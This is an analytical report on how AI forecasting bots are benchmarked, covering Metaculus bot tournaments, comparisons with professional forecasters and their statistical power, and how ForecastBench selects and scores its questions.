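One of Metaculus's own bots used GPT-4o throughout and finished 4th of 55 in its first season, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. The simplest explanation is that the competing bots got better, but Metaculus treats the decline as weak evidence of that, partly because OpenAI updated GPT-4o during that time and Metaculus changed the bot's news source and prompt. Late entrants also affect the ranks, because they start with zero points and push any bot with a negative total further down.

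### Testing a model or testing a system

A forecasting bot consists of a language model and the code around it, which developers call scaffolding. This code searches for news, writes the prompts, and combines several answers into one forecast. A bot's high rank alone doesn't show whether the model or the scaffolding was responsible.

Metaculus enters its own bots, which share a prompt of about 30 lines and differ mostly in the model they use. Each bot searches the internet, answers the question five times and submits a combined forecast. The prompt includes instructions to consider how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how the answer could turn out to be No or Yes, along with a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. These bots stay the same all season and can't win prizes.

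Outside developers can change any part of their bots at any time, and some of their bots do far more research. One developer told Dhawka and colleagues about a question that depended on how many cities a web page would list. The bot took a picture of the page and counted 29 dots. The page dated from 2022, and the bot looked up the author on LinkedIn and found that he had changed jobs at about the time the updates stopped. It concluded that nobody was likely to add a city and gave a 90% probability to the answer being 29. A bot that only reads a summary of the news would probably have missed these details.

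The fixed-prompt bots allow fairly clean comparisons between models. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight models in two versions each, a standard one and one that reasoned for longer. The longer-reasoning version won all eight comparisons. If extra reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 2⁸, or about 0.4%. The true chance is somewhat higher because all the pairs answered the same questions, so a set of questions that happened to suit one version would have helped it in all eight comparisons.

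The benefit of extra reasoning also varied a lot. GPT-5.1 gained almost 7 peer points per question from it, while GPT-5.2 gained about 2. A year earlier, o1 had done better at the higher setting and o3 had done worse. Extra reasoning probably helps current models, but one season is not enough to tell by how much.

Metaculus used the same approach to compare search services, with eleven bots that all ran DeepSeek-R1. The bot using Perplexity's Sonar Pro averaged 3.47 points per question, and the one using AskNews, a news search service, averaged 3.23. Both confidence intervals extended several points in either direction. Metaculus reasonably concludes that no provider is clearly better than another, but the result is weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter. AskNews's interval also overlapped with that of a bot that did no research, even though search almost certainly helps with questions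 about current events, so the test may have been too small to detect real differences. Averaging the differences between two bots' scores question by question would be more sensitive than checking whether their separate intervals overlap.

Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports, after three seasons of comparisons, that the leading service changes from season to season. Its earlier *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* (2025) had rated AskNews better than its rivals.

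### Why the simple bots fell behind

For the first year, the fixed-prompt bots did embarrassingly well against systems that had taken much more work. The best of them finished 4th, 6th, 1st and 2nd in the first four seasons. It then came 14th of 134 in autumn 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. (Another Metaculus bot, with more elaborate search, came 10th in the autumn.)

Metaculus sees this as a sign that scaffolding has become more useful. The larger field can't explain the fall, since 2nd of 96 is the top 2% and 18th of 173 is the top 10%. But outside developers also switched to better models. When the fixed-prompt o3 bot came second in 2025, most of its competitors were avoiding o3 because of the cost. By that autumn, 34 of the 39 developers who answered a survey were using a frontier model, one of the most capable available.

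In the spring, the best fixed-prompt bot used GPT-5.1. Nine of the ten highest-placed outside developers who answered the survey used GPT-5.4, a newer model, in their final forecasts. Outside developers can switch to a better model mid-season, while the fixed-prompt bots don't change. So the drop from 2nd to 18th reflects both better scaffolding and newer models, and the rankings don't show how much each contributed.

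Comparisons that hold the model fixed are more informative. In early 2025, a hobbyist's bot that used only GPT-4o and a smaller version of it finished 8th, while the fixed-prompt GPT-4o bot came second to last. In autumn 2025, the top five scaffolded bots running GPT-5 beat the plain GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 peer points per question. The best plain models improve by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding raises scores as much as about nine months of model progress. That estimate may be too high, because the top five of many bots probably owe part of their lead to luck.

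It is much harder to say which parts of the scaffolding help. Metaculus compared 33 features of developers' bots with their spring scores, and none was statistically significantly related to performance after a correction for the number of tests. Four features passed the usual 5% threshold before the correction, but chance alone would produce one or two. Some promising results from the autumn were also weaker in the spring. The correlation between the number of research sources and performance fell from 0.42 to 0.19. Setting a maximum and minimum forecast had a correlation of 0.48 with scores among the autumn's prize winners, but −0.03 among the spring entrants. Such surveys can't hold the rest of the bot constant, so the fixed-prompt experiments are more trustworthy, although they are narrower in scope.

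Developers also have trouble working out what improves a bot. Dhawka and colleagues found that developers often added complexity that didn't help. One developer's bot combined 54 predictions for each forecast but was still among the less competitive bots in the sample. Another developer's tests cost about a dollar per question, so testing on 100 questions would take a noticeable share of any prize.

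### The continuous model leaderboard

Each seasonal table covers only the bots that entered that season, which makes progress in models harder to follow. Metaculus therefore also runs the major models with its fixed prompt on most of the site's open questions and updates a separate leaderboard as the questions resolve.

This leaderboard uses head-to-head scores to place all the models on one scale, with GPT-4o fixed at 0. As a simplified example, if one model beats GPT-4o by 10 points on the questions they share, and a newer model beats that one by 5 on other shared questions, the newer model scores about 15, even if it never competed with GPT-4o. Unlike a seasonal peer score, this score doesn't fall just because stronger models enter.

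The method works only if a model's skill stays roughly constant. But a model's forecasts get worse as its training data becomes outdated, so the leaderboard uses only forecasts made within a year of the model's first one. Without this limit, a new model could look better than it is by beating old models whose forecasts had worsened.

In a copy of the Metaculus leaderboard from June 2026, the pros scored 36.0 and the community forecast scored 22.4. The best models were Claude Opus 4.5 at 19.5, Gemini 3 Pro at 18.0 and GPT-5.1 at 16.1. Using a straight-line projection, Metaculus projects that the best plain model will catch up with the pros around June 2027. The leaderboard leaves out scaffolded systems, which explains how the pros could be so far ahead on it when a team of the ten best bots had nearly caught up with them in the spring.

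Even with a fixed prompt, the ranking of models is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 led the models on the leaderboard, but when Metaculus ranked its own bots on the spring tournament's questions, GPT-5.1 came first and Claude Opus 4.5 wasn't in the top twelve. The leaderboard draws on more questions, but the models may not have answered the same ones. The shared prompt may also suit some models better than others, so a model with a low score might forecast better with a different prompt.

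### Points gained and lost through the interface

Bots lose some points for reasons that have little to do with forecasting skill. They miss questions when a model provider has an outage or when they return an answer in the wrong format. According to Metaculus, the developer of one leading bot calculated that the bot had lost about 150 points by missing ten questions and another 80 by confusing the units on one question. In the spring, only 66 points separated ninth place from tenth.

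A missed question counts as zero, so missing one hurts a good bot and helps a bad one, whose expected score is negative. On numeric questions, bots submit a probability distribution over a range, and Metaculus rejects any that puts almost no probability inside it. Without a valid forecast, the bot gets zero instead of a peer score that could have been as low as −408. A very wrong forecast that is accepted can therefore score worse than an even more wrong one that is rejected. People get similar protection because their interface doesn't let them enter such forecasts. Yes/no questions have no such protection, and a bot that gives 99.9% to the wrong answer can lose up to 691 points, about what the spring winner earned on 37 average questions.

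Other failures are harder to notice. One developer told Dhawka and colleagues about a bug that replaced part of a prompt with the wrong text. The model still gave plausible answers, but they were probably much worse. Bugs can also affect many bots at once, because many developers start from the same template. In the second quarter of 2025, a large share of the bots had a fault in the code for reading multiple-choice answers, and Metaculus relaunched the eight affected questions. If Metaculus had kept the original scores, bots without the fault would have gained points from their competitors' faulty forecasts.

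Bots can also gain points by putting spikes of probability on whole numbers when the answer has to be one. One question asked how many commercial aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, with a range from 0 to 150. Metaculus at first treated it as a continuous question, as if 61.5 aircraft were possible. On such questions, a bot submits its distribution as 201 points, which divide the range into 200 bins. Each bin on the Airbus question was 0.75 aircraft wide, so only three out of four contained a whole number. A bot could move the probability from the empty bins to the others, giving every possible answer about a third more. This would add 0.29 to its log score whatever the outcome. With a range from 0 to 50, only one bin in four would contain a whole number, and the gain would be 1.39.

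When a question's answer must be a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver, a bot can submit a forecast with a spike at each whole number, which Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". Human forecasters also know that Airbus won't deliver half an aircraft, but they have to shape their distributions by clicking on a screen, while a bot can submit 200 separate values through code. When Metaculus discovers the problem, it removes the bot's advantage by converting the question to a discrete format that allows only whole numbers.

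Bots could also make much taller spikes than people. Metaculus' *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting* announced that the maximum probability a bot could put in one bin would fall from 59% to 20%, the same as in the human interface. Under the old limit, a bot could have earned a log score ln(0.59/0.20), or 1.08, higher than a person who was equally sure of the right value. Some spikes reflect real confidence, and one developer told Dhawka and colleagues that he added them when the bot was highly certain of a particular value. The lower limit makes it harder for such a bot to express its confidence, but it holds bots and people to the same maximum.

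## How many questions are needed: Metaculus professionals against bots, 2024 to 2026

The first live tests of language models against human forecasters used few questions. *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (Schoenegger and Park, 2023) tested GPT-4 in a Metaculus tournament that ran from July to October 2023. On 23 yes/no questions, GPT-4 was significantly less accurate than the human crowd and not significantly better than answering 50% every time.

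In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, twelve models forecast 31 questions from a later tournament. Their combined forecasts got a Brier score of 0.20, against 0.19 for a crowd of 925 people. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 31 questions, that does not show that the models and the crowd were equally accurate.

### Why "no significant difference" is not a tie

Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if the two sides are equally good. A high p-value can mean that the sides are equally good or that there were too few questions to detect a difference.

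Suppose the difference between the models' and the crowd's Brier scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions. With 31 questions, the standard error would be about 0.036, so the models could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.06 better than the crowd to 0.08 worse. Those limits are three and four times the 0.02 difference that Halawi and colleagues treat as large. With the same standard deviation, GPT-4 would have needed a score below about 0.17 on its 23 questions to be significantly better than always answering 50%. A forecaster as good as Halawi and colleagues' system, which scored 0.179, would not have reached that threshold.

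Metaculus had the same problem when it reported that its professionals had beaten the best bot at the end of 2024, "but not with statistical significance". One reader commented that she first took this to mean that bots were almost as good as the professionals, then realised that a study with only one question could have reported the same thing. Another reader asked Metaculus to report the size of the gap first, and Metaculus agreed that its title, about bots closing the gap, was a bit dramatic.

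### Six comparisons with the professionals

Since July 2024, Metaculus has compared a team of ten pros with a team of top bots in six seasons. The scores below are average head-to-head scores, and a negative score means the pros were ahead.

| Season | Bots' score | 95% interval | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
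| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.0014 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | below 0.0001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | 0.935 |

The first result comes from Metaculus's *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* (2024) and is based on 113 questions. The next four are based on 96, 96, 93 and 99. Wilson published the summer result on 1 December 2026. The interval in the last row follows from the p-value, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points.

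Dividing a score by 100 and taking the exponential turns it into a ratio of probabilities. The 20-point gap in the second quarter of 2025 gives e^0.20, or 1.22, so the pros typically gave about 22% more probability than the bots to what happened. If the pros gave it 70%, the bots would have given it about 57%. The gap in spring 2026 corresponds to a difference of 1.3%, or 70% against 69.1%.

Metaculus also illustrates the −8.9 from late 2024 with a hypothetical example. If each event in a series has a 50% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 30% or 70% at random would trail one who always says 50% by about 9 points on average.

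Metaculus picks the bot team using questions that the pros don't answer. In the spring, it ranked the bots by their total peer score on those questions and took the top ten. If it had used the questions the pros also answered, it would have picked some bots that were just lucky on them, and that luck would have counted in the comparison with the pros. The team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts on yes/no questions and the average of their distributions on numeric ones.

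The ranking is noisy near the cutoff. The bots cassi and jonahSingerbot finished in the spring's top ten overall but missed the team, while laertes and nostreambot finished outside the top ten and made the team.

The 2024 rules instead allowed a smaller team if it had done better on the bot-only questions, so the team had nine bots in the third quarter and only one in the fourth. (Metaculus later found a calculation error and said that the third-quarter team should have had ten.) The fourth-quarter bot, Phil Godzin's pgodzinai, had scored 29.0 on Metaculus's baseline scale, compared with 26.3 for the top ten together. That lead could easily have been luck, so the −8.9 may not reflect what the best available team could do.

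### From a score to a sample size

The averages in the table don't show the very large differences on single questions. At the end of 2024, one question asked whether Miami's lowest temperature in December would stay at or above Anchorage's highest. Pgodzinai gave this 12% and the pros 86%. It happened, and the bot lost 197 points. Another question asked whether at least two million people in Alabama would be living in drought at the end of the year. The bot gave this 37% and the pros 91%. The answer was No, and the bot gained 195 points.

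Some of these points went to the less well-informed forecaster. The pros gave Nvidia a 72% chance of being the world's most valuable company at the end of 2024, knowing that it was worth $3.6 trillion. Pgodzinai gave it 3%, apparently because it put Nvidia's value at $1.2 trillion. Nvidia didn't finish first, so the bot earned 124 points from its mistake. Averaged over 96 questions, that is 1.3 points per question, about the same as the gap between the teams in spring 2026.

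Metaculus also points out that if pgodzinai's forecasts on its five worst questions had been right, all five events would have happened less than once in a thousand tries. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the outcomes of any forecaster's five worst questions out of 96 will look improbable. By the same calculation, the actual outcomes of the bot's five best questions had a chance of about 1 in 2,100 under the pros' forecasts.

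The number of questions needed depends on this spread. If σ is the standard deviation of the score differences between the two sides and n is the number of questions, the standard error of the average difference is σ/√n. The average difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, a test would detect it only half the time, because the measured average is as likely to fall below the true gap as above it. Researchers often aim to detect a real gap 80% of the time. That requires a further 0.84 standard errors, since a normally distributed average falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its true value 20% of the time. The true gap d must therefore be at least 2.8σ/√n, which rearranges to

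n = (2.8σ/d)².

The spring 2026 interval has a half-width of 3.62 points, which implies a standard error of about 1.82 and a standard deviation of about 18, compared with about 42 in the second quarter of 2025.

| True gap in points | Questions needed if σ is 18 | Questions needed if σ is 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 26 | about 140 |
| 5 | about 100 | about 550 |
| 2.5 | about 410 | about 2,200 |
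| 1.25 | about 1,650 | about 8,800 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions. The 93 questions in the second quarter of 2025 were enough to reliably detect a gap of about 12 points, so they easily detected the 20-point gap that quarter. The 99 questions in spring 2026 were enough to reliably detect a gap of about 5 points. If the pros' true lead that season was 1.25 points, a test that size would have found it statistically significant only about one time in ten.

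At 99 shared questions a season and three seasons a year, Metaculus would need more than five years to collect 1,650 questions. The bots would be running on different models long before then, so the average would not describe any single generation of bots.

The drop in the standard deviation from 42 to 18 suggests that the bots' forecasts had moved much closer to the pros', because a difference as large as 197 points on one question is possible only when the two sides disagree sharply.

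### Winning more questions without winning by more

In spring 2026, the pros scored better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. The pros' lead in number of wins was statistically significant. If each side had been equally likely to win each question, and the questions were independent, a split at least that uneven would have happened only about 1% of the time.

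That count is a poor measure of skill, though, because it rewards overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 90% while another says 99%. The second forecaster will win nine times out of ten, by about 10 points each time, but lose the tenth time by 230 points, for an average loss of about 14 points per question. The average head-to-head score is the better measure, but the count does suggest that the two teams' forecasts were not interchangeable.

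In late 2024, the pros and the bot pgodzinai were both well calibrated, but the pros were better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The pros' average forecast was 44 percentage points higher on questions that resolved Yes than on those that resolved No, compared with 26 points for pgodzinai. Metaculus suspects that the pros were better at finding information.

### Questions that rise and fall together

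The sample-size formula assumes that each question provides independent evidence, but many of the 2024 questions didn't. Metaculus asked only yes/no questions that year, so it split multiple-choice questions into one question per option and numeric questions into one per threshold, such as whether President Biden would sign more than two executive orders, more than three, or more than four. A bot that misjudged how many orders Biden would sign could lose points on the whole set.

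Suppose the questions come in groups of m, and the score differences within each group have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be with independent questions, so the effective number of questions is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If 100 questions come in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they provide about as much information as 33 independent questions. The confidence interval is about 1.7 times as wide as the one from the usual formula, which assumes all 100 are independent.

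The relevant correlation is between the score differences. If the pros and the bots agree about petrol prices, the differences on five petrol price questions will all be near zero, whatever happens to the price. Correlation becomes a problem when one side has a different view of the oil market and gains or loses on all five.

At the end of 2024, Metaculus gave related questions lower weights, so the 280 questions that only bots answered counted as 237.6. Since 2025, every question that both pros and bots answered has had full weight, so the published intervals are calculated as if these questions were all independent. If the 99 questions in spring 2026 had come in groups of three, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they would have counted as about 62 independent questions, and the interval would have run from about −5.8 to 3.3.

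In 2024, Metaculus split multiple-choice questions into a separate question for each option, and bots often gave the options probabilities that added up to more than 150%. Godzin had his bot group related questions and forecast them together, and he suspected that this explained much of its success. He expected to lose the advantage in 2025, when Metaculus began asking multiple-choice questions directly, in a format that forced the probabilities to add up to 100%.

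### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The first four comparisons show no clear trend. Metaculus notes that the true score could have been −15 throughout, which is within all four intervals. The later improvement is too large to be noise. The bots gained 18.8 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, and combining the two standard errors gives an interval of roughly 9 to 28 points for the gain.

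Different types of question could still explain part of the change. The 2024 tournaments had only yes/no questions, and Wilson and Bash, who analysed the first quarter of 2025 for Metaculus, suggest that new question types helped the pros that quarter.

| Season | Yes/no | Numeric | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | −9.8 | −8.7 | −37.5 |
| April to June 2025 | −14.8 | −23.2 | −32.9 |
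| Spring 2026 | −2.51 | 3.47 | −5.02 |

The bots' score on yes/no questions in early 2025 was close to their overall score in late 2024, so multiple-choice questions can explain most of the decline in early 2025. But they explain little of the later recovery. Their share fell from 17 of 93 questions in the second quarter of 2025 to 9 of 99 in spring 2026. With the spring 2026 mix of question types, the bots would have scored about −18.7 in the second quarter of 2025 instead of −20. The scores for each question type are unreliable because they are based on few questions, with only nine behind the spring multiple-choice score.

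The spring questions may also have left less room for disagreement. If that had shrunk every difference in proportion to the fall in the standard deviation, the pros' lead would have dropped from 20 points to about 9. It dropped to 1.25, and 9 is well outside the spring interval, so the bots very probably closed much of the gap.

The pros were changing too, in two ways that should have made them harder for the bots to match. In 2025 they told Metaculus that they had improved by learning to work as a team and adopting each other's forecasting habits, and that this had helped more than AI tools. They also had three days per question in spring 2026, up from two a year earlier.

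The timing of the bots' improvement is unclear because there is no comparison with the pros for autumn 2025. Metaculus held a bot tournament that season and published *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey*, but in May 2026 it still counted only four comparisons with the pros. The jump from −20 to −1.25 therefore spans more than six months between tournaments with pros, and the bots may have improved steadily during that time.

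### How close is close enough to call a tie?

To show that two forecasters are equally good, a researcher must decide beforehand how large a difference would still count as equal. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out a larger difference. At the usual 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie within the chosen margin.

For spring 2026, the 90% interval runs from about −4.3 to 1.8, so the teams would count as equivalent with a margin of 5 points either way, but not with a margin of 3. Metaculus did not set a margin in advance, and rightly says that the result should not be confused with a tie. The margin also has to be strict enough to make a finding of equivalence meaningful, and the one in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* was not.

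The summer result was closer to a tie, with a gap of 0.26 points (p = 0.935), but by itself it is weaker evidence of near equality than the spring result. The summer's standard error was about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in the spring, so the summer data are consistent with a larger lead for either side. The p-value does not mean there is a 93.5% chance that the teams are equal.

If the true gap was the same in both seasons, we can average the two results, giving more weight to the more precise one. The combined estimate is −1.0, with a 95% interval from about −4.1 to 2.1, so a large lead for the pros is unlikely, but either team could have a small lead. Wilson finds no significant change between the two seasons (p = 0.784), so the smaller gap in the summer is not evidence of further progress.

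Some of the p-values in Metaculus's reports come from one-sided tests, so they can't be compared directly with the two-sided ones. A two-sided test can detect that either team is better, while Metaculus's one-sided tests can detect only that the pros are, so they give half the p-value when the pros are ahead. Metaculus reported a one-sided p-value of 0.247 for the spring, equivalent to the 0.49 in the table. Comparing 0.247 with the summer's 0.935 would exaggerate the change.

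The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test can also decide whether a result counts as significant. The pros' lead in late 2024 had a two-sided p-value of 0.079, but a one-sided test would have given about 0.04. A one-sided test was reasonable when the question was whether the pros still had an advantage, but a two-sided test is more appropriate now that either side could plausibly win.

### Individual pros and larger bot teams

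The pros have kept a clearer lead as individuals. In both 2025 comparisons, all ten finished ahead of every bot. In spring 2026, nine did, and GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas beat the tenth. By the summer, only four pros were ahead of every bot, though pros still took six of the top ten places.

Preseen-Chestnut finished only 15th in the spring because these rankings use total scores and it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. It averaged 23.2 points per question, higher than six of the ten pros, but the interval around that average ran from 11 to 35, so it may have been lucky. With over a hundred bots in the field, a few are likely to do well by chance, which makes it more impressive that the pros took the top places in the spring.

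Unlike the bots, the pros could also see each other's forecasts and discuss each question in the comments, so an individual pro's forecast could draw on the work of nine colleagues. This may partly explain why the pros did so much better individually than as a team. Combining forecasts helps most when the forecasters make different mistakes, and the pros had the chance to correct some of each other's mistakes before their forecasts were combined.

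Combining bots helped up to a point. In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The four-bot team scored best, but the differences among these small teams could easily be due to chance. Choosing four after seeing the results would have given the bots an unfair advantage, so Metaculus has good reason to fix the team size in advance.

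Adding weaker bots beyond the first ten made the team's forecasts worse. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, a substantial lead for the pros, who typically gave about 13% more probability to what happened. The near tie is between ten professionals and ten bots selected for their results. ForecastBench, whose researchers concluded in 2026 that models had likely reached parity with superforecasters, uses far more questions, many of them generated automatically.

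## Which questions get asked: ForecastBench's question pool

Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute releases 500 yes/no questions for ForecastBench, more than Metaculus asked its bots in all of spring 2026. Software chooses every question. Half are dataset questions, which it generates by using public data series to fill in templates. The other half are market questions, which it takes from four forecasting platforms.

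### How a round comes together

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a question bank that a program updates every night by adding new questions, removing those that have resolved, and recording the latest data and prices. The dataset questions come from five sources, and Paleka and colleagues found that each has only one to four templates.

| Source | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
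| ACLED | Political violence and protest | Will Niger have more protests in the 30 days before a given date than in an average 30 days of the past year? |
| DBnomics | Temperatures at French weather stations | Will Abbeville be warmer on a given date than on the day forecasts are due? |
| FRED | Economic statistics | Will a euro interest rate have risen by a given date? |
| Wikipedia | Chess ratings, swimming records, vaccines | Will Sarasadat Khademalsharieh's chess rating have risen by at least 1%? |
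| Yahoo! Finance | Share prices | Will a company's shares close higher on a given date than on the day forecasts are due? |

Forecasters answer each dataset question for eight dates, from seven days to ten years ahead. In the first round, they estimated how likely Abbeville was to be warmer on each of the eight dates, from 28 July 2024 to 19 July 2034, than it was on 21 July 2024. The ten-year forecast mostly depends on whether 21 July 2024 was hot or cold for the season.

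Market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and each needs only one forecast, for the final outcome. One question from 2024 was whether a politician in a G20 country would blame a deepfake for losing a major election before 2025. The Metaculus community gave this a 29% chance. Another was whether the Cavendish, the standard supermarket banana, would fall below half of world banana exports in any year before 2035.

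The program draws the questions ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people in the rounds that include them. It also records each market's price that day, called the freeze value, which some forecasters see. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds write in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* that developers get the questions at midnight UTC on the due date and have 24 hours to submit forecasts. The first forecasts resolve within two weeks. After that, the program checks every night for new figures from the data sources and new resolutions on the platforms.

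### The case for letting software choose

The main benefit is the number of questions. If the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, then by the formula in the previous section, reliably detecting a true gap of 0.02 takes about 780 independent questions. Two rounds of ForecastBench contain more than that.

Automation also keeps the rounds regular and gives the institute's researchers little opportunity to favour anyone, for example by dropping a question because the models did badly on similar ones. The code and the question sets are public, so an outsider can rebuild a dataset question from its template and check the answer against the source.

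People still influence which questions get asked, but they do so earlier, when they pick the sources, templates and filters. Karger and colleagues use a small language model to discard low-quality questions, and they take market questions that attract a lot of trading. Filtering is useful because anyone can post a question on Manifold, including "Will I lift weights today?" In each month of late 2024, more than half of the questions that resolved there had fewer than 12 forecasters. But Paleka and colleagues found that filtering by activity also removes many sensible questions, especially ones that resolve before many people have had time to forecast.

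### Which topics dominate

In 2024 the question bank held 6,402 usable questions, and 3,220 of them came from ACLED, a database of political violence and protest. Paleka and colleagues cite these counts as evidence that ForecastBench is heavily skewed towards security and defence. The bank is, but the test is much less skewed because the program draws an equal number of questions from each source where it can. The RAND initiative had too few questions to fill its share, and the last column below assumes that the other platforms made up the shortfall equally.

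| Source | Questions in the bank | Share of the bank | Approximate share of a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED | 3,220 | 50% | 10% |
| Yahoo! Finance | 509 | 8% | 10% |
| Wikipedia | 428 | 7% | 10% |
| FRED | 166 | 3% | 10% |
| DBnomics | 52 | 1% | 10% |
| Polymarket | 914 | 14% | 15% |
| Metaculus | 722 | 11% | 15% |
| Manifold | 372 | 6% | 15% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | 19 | 0.3% | 4% |

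Equal sampling creates a different problem by giving small sources disproportionate weight. DBnomics had only 52 questions, all about French temperatures, so a round with 50 of them would include nearly every weather station. If forecasts are due during a heatwave, most of those stations will be cooler a month later, and most of the questions will resolve No. If the score differences between two forecasters had a correlation of 0.5 across the stations, the 50 questions would provide about as much information as two independent ones. Share prices also tend to rise and fall together. Karger and colleagues treat all questions as independent in their significance tests and acknowledge that this may overstate their confidence. They are reassured by the variety of sources, but that doesn't address correlations within a source.

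The market questions reflect what each platform's users like to forecast. In the 2024 bank, 51% of Polymarket's questions were about sports. Metaculus's largest category was science and technology, with 24%, and 41% of Manifold's questions fitted none of the named categories. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) reports that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections account for over 80% of the money traded on Polymarket, so choosing heavily traded questions probably pushes the bank further towards those topics. The program samples evenly across topics within each source to reduce this imbalance, but it can't remove it fully because Polymarket had only three questions on health and seven on the environment.

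### Short horizons come first

A new system first appears on a preliminary leaderboard about ten days after it submits forecasts, once 225 dataset questions have resolved. Only its 7-day forecasts can have come due by then. It joins the main leaderboard after 50 days, when only its 7-day and 30-day forecasts have come due. Even the three-year forecasts from the first round, in July 2024, don't come due until July 2027, so no dataset forecast more than a year ahead has been scored yet.

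Dataset questions also resolve on a fixed schedule, while many market questions stay open for months or years. The first published comparison with humans used 422 dataset forecasts and only 76 market forecasts, some of which the researchers had to score provisionally against the latest crowd forecast. To keep dataset questions from dominating, they average the scores for each type separately and weight the two averages equally. In *The Copier Line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's published data, Dominus (2026) reports that the superforecasters' overall score in August 2026 was based on 521 dataset questions and 57 market questions. Each market question therefore counted about nine times as much as each dataset question.

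The market questions that resolve early may also be unrepresentative. The question about bananas can resolve before 2035 only if the answer is Yes. If 100 such questions each have a 10% chance of resolving Yes by their deadline, a forecaster who answers 10% to all of them is perfectly calibrated. But until the deadlines arrive, only the questions where the event happened will have a final score, and the forecaster will get a Brier score of 0.81 on each. Scoring only these questions affects everyone who answered them, but it favours forecasters who lean towards Yes.

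Dominus found that half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so they were nearly settled before anyone forecast them. Such questions can reveal that a forecaster is badly misinformed, but they do little to separate good forecasters from each other. If an event's true probability is 3%, a forecast of 6% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0009.

### Coin flips and rare events

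That small penalty comes from the Brier score itself. A forecaster who always reports an event's base rate, meaning how often such events happen, has an expected score equal to the chance term p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a coin flip but only 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance, so even a perfect forecaster can't score much better than the base rate on rare events.

Paleka and colleagues show how this can distort a ranking. In their example, a test has 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 about rare events with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the other questions. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves its Brier score on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15.

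| Forecaster | Coin-flip questions | Rare events | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only base rates | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
| Perfect on rare events | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Better on coin flips | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

The third forecaster wins easily, although reaching 0.15 takes only moderate skill. A forecaster can do it by sorting the coin-flip questions into two equal groups and assigning accurate probabilities to each, for example 82% and 18%. The second forecaster can foresee every rare event, which could be far more useful to a government worried about coups or epidemics.

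The log score weights the two much more equally. Perfect knowledge of the rare events improves the average log score by 0.099 over reporting base rates, and sorting the coin flips improves it by 0.108. Paleka and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting both scores, along with calibration.

Their example of a papal election shows how little the Brier score can reflect useful knowledge. There are 100 cardinals, and one question for each asks whether he will become pope. A forecaster who gives everyone 1% gets an average Brier score of 0.0099. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecast is much more useful, but it improves the score only to 0.0085.

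Base rates also make raw Brier scores hard to compare between tournaments. In Metaculus's bot tournaments, the share of yes/no questions that resolved No fell from 80% in the second quarter of 2025 to 67% in spring 2026, so the same constant forecast would have scored quite differently in the two seasons. Metaculus notes that the later figure is close to the roughly 70% on the rest of its site.

| Answer to every question | Brier score with 80% No | Brier score with 67% No |
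|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 33% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.33 |

A program that always forecast each season's share of Yes answers would have scored 0.16 in the first season and 0.22 in the second. Partly because such differences don't reflect skill, ForecastBench adjusts its scores for the difficulty of each question.

### Are these the questions that matter?

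In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment argues that ForecastBench mostly tests questions the company's clients would never ask. The company, which grew out of the Good Judgment Project, sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the matter. It points out that nobody would hire superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a city, because meteorologists have models for that. Language models should do well on such questions, since there is plenty of historical data and the base rates are clear. Clients are more likely to ask about a new geopolitical crisis, where data is thin and the situation is changing quickly.

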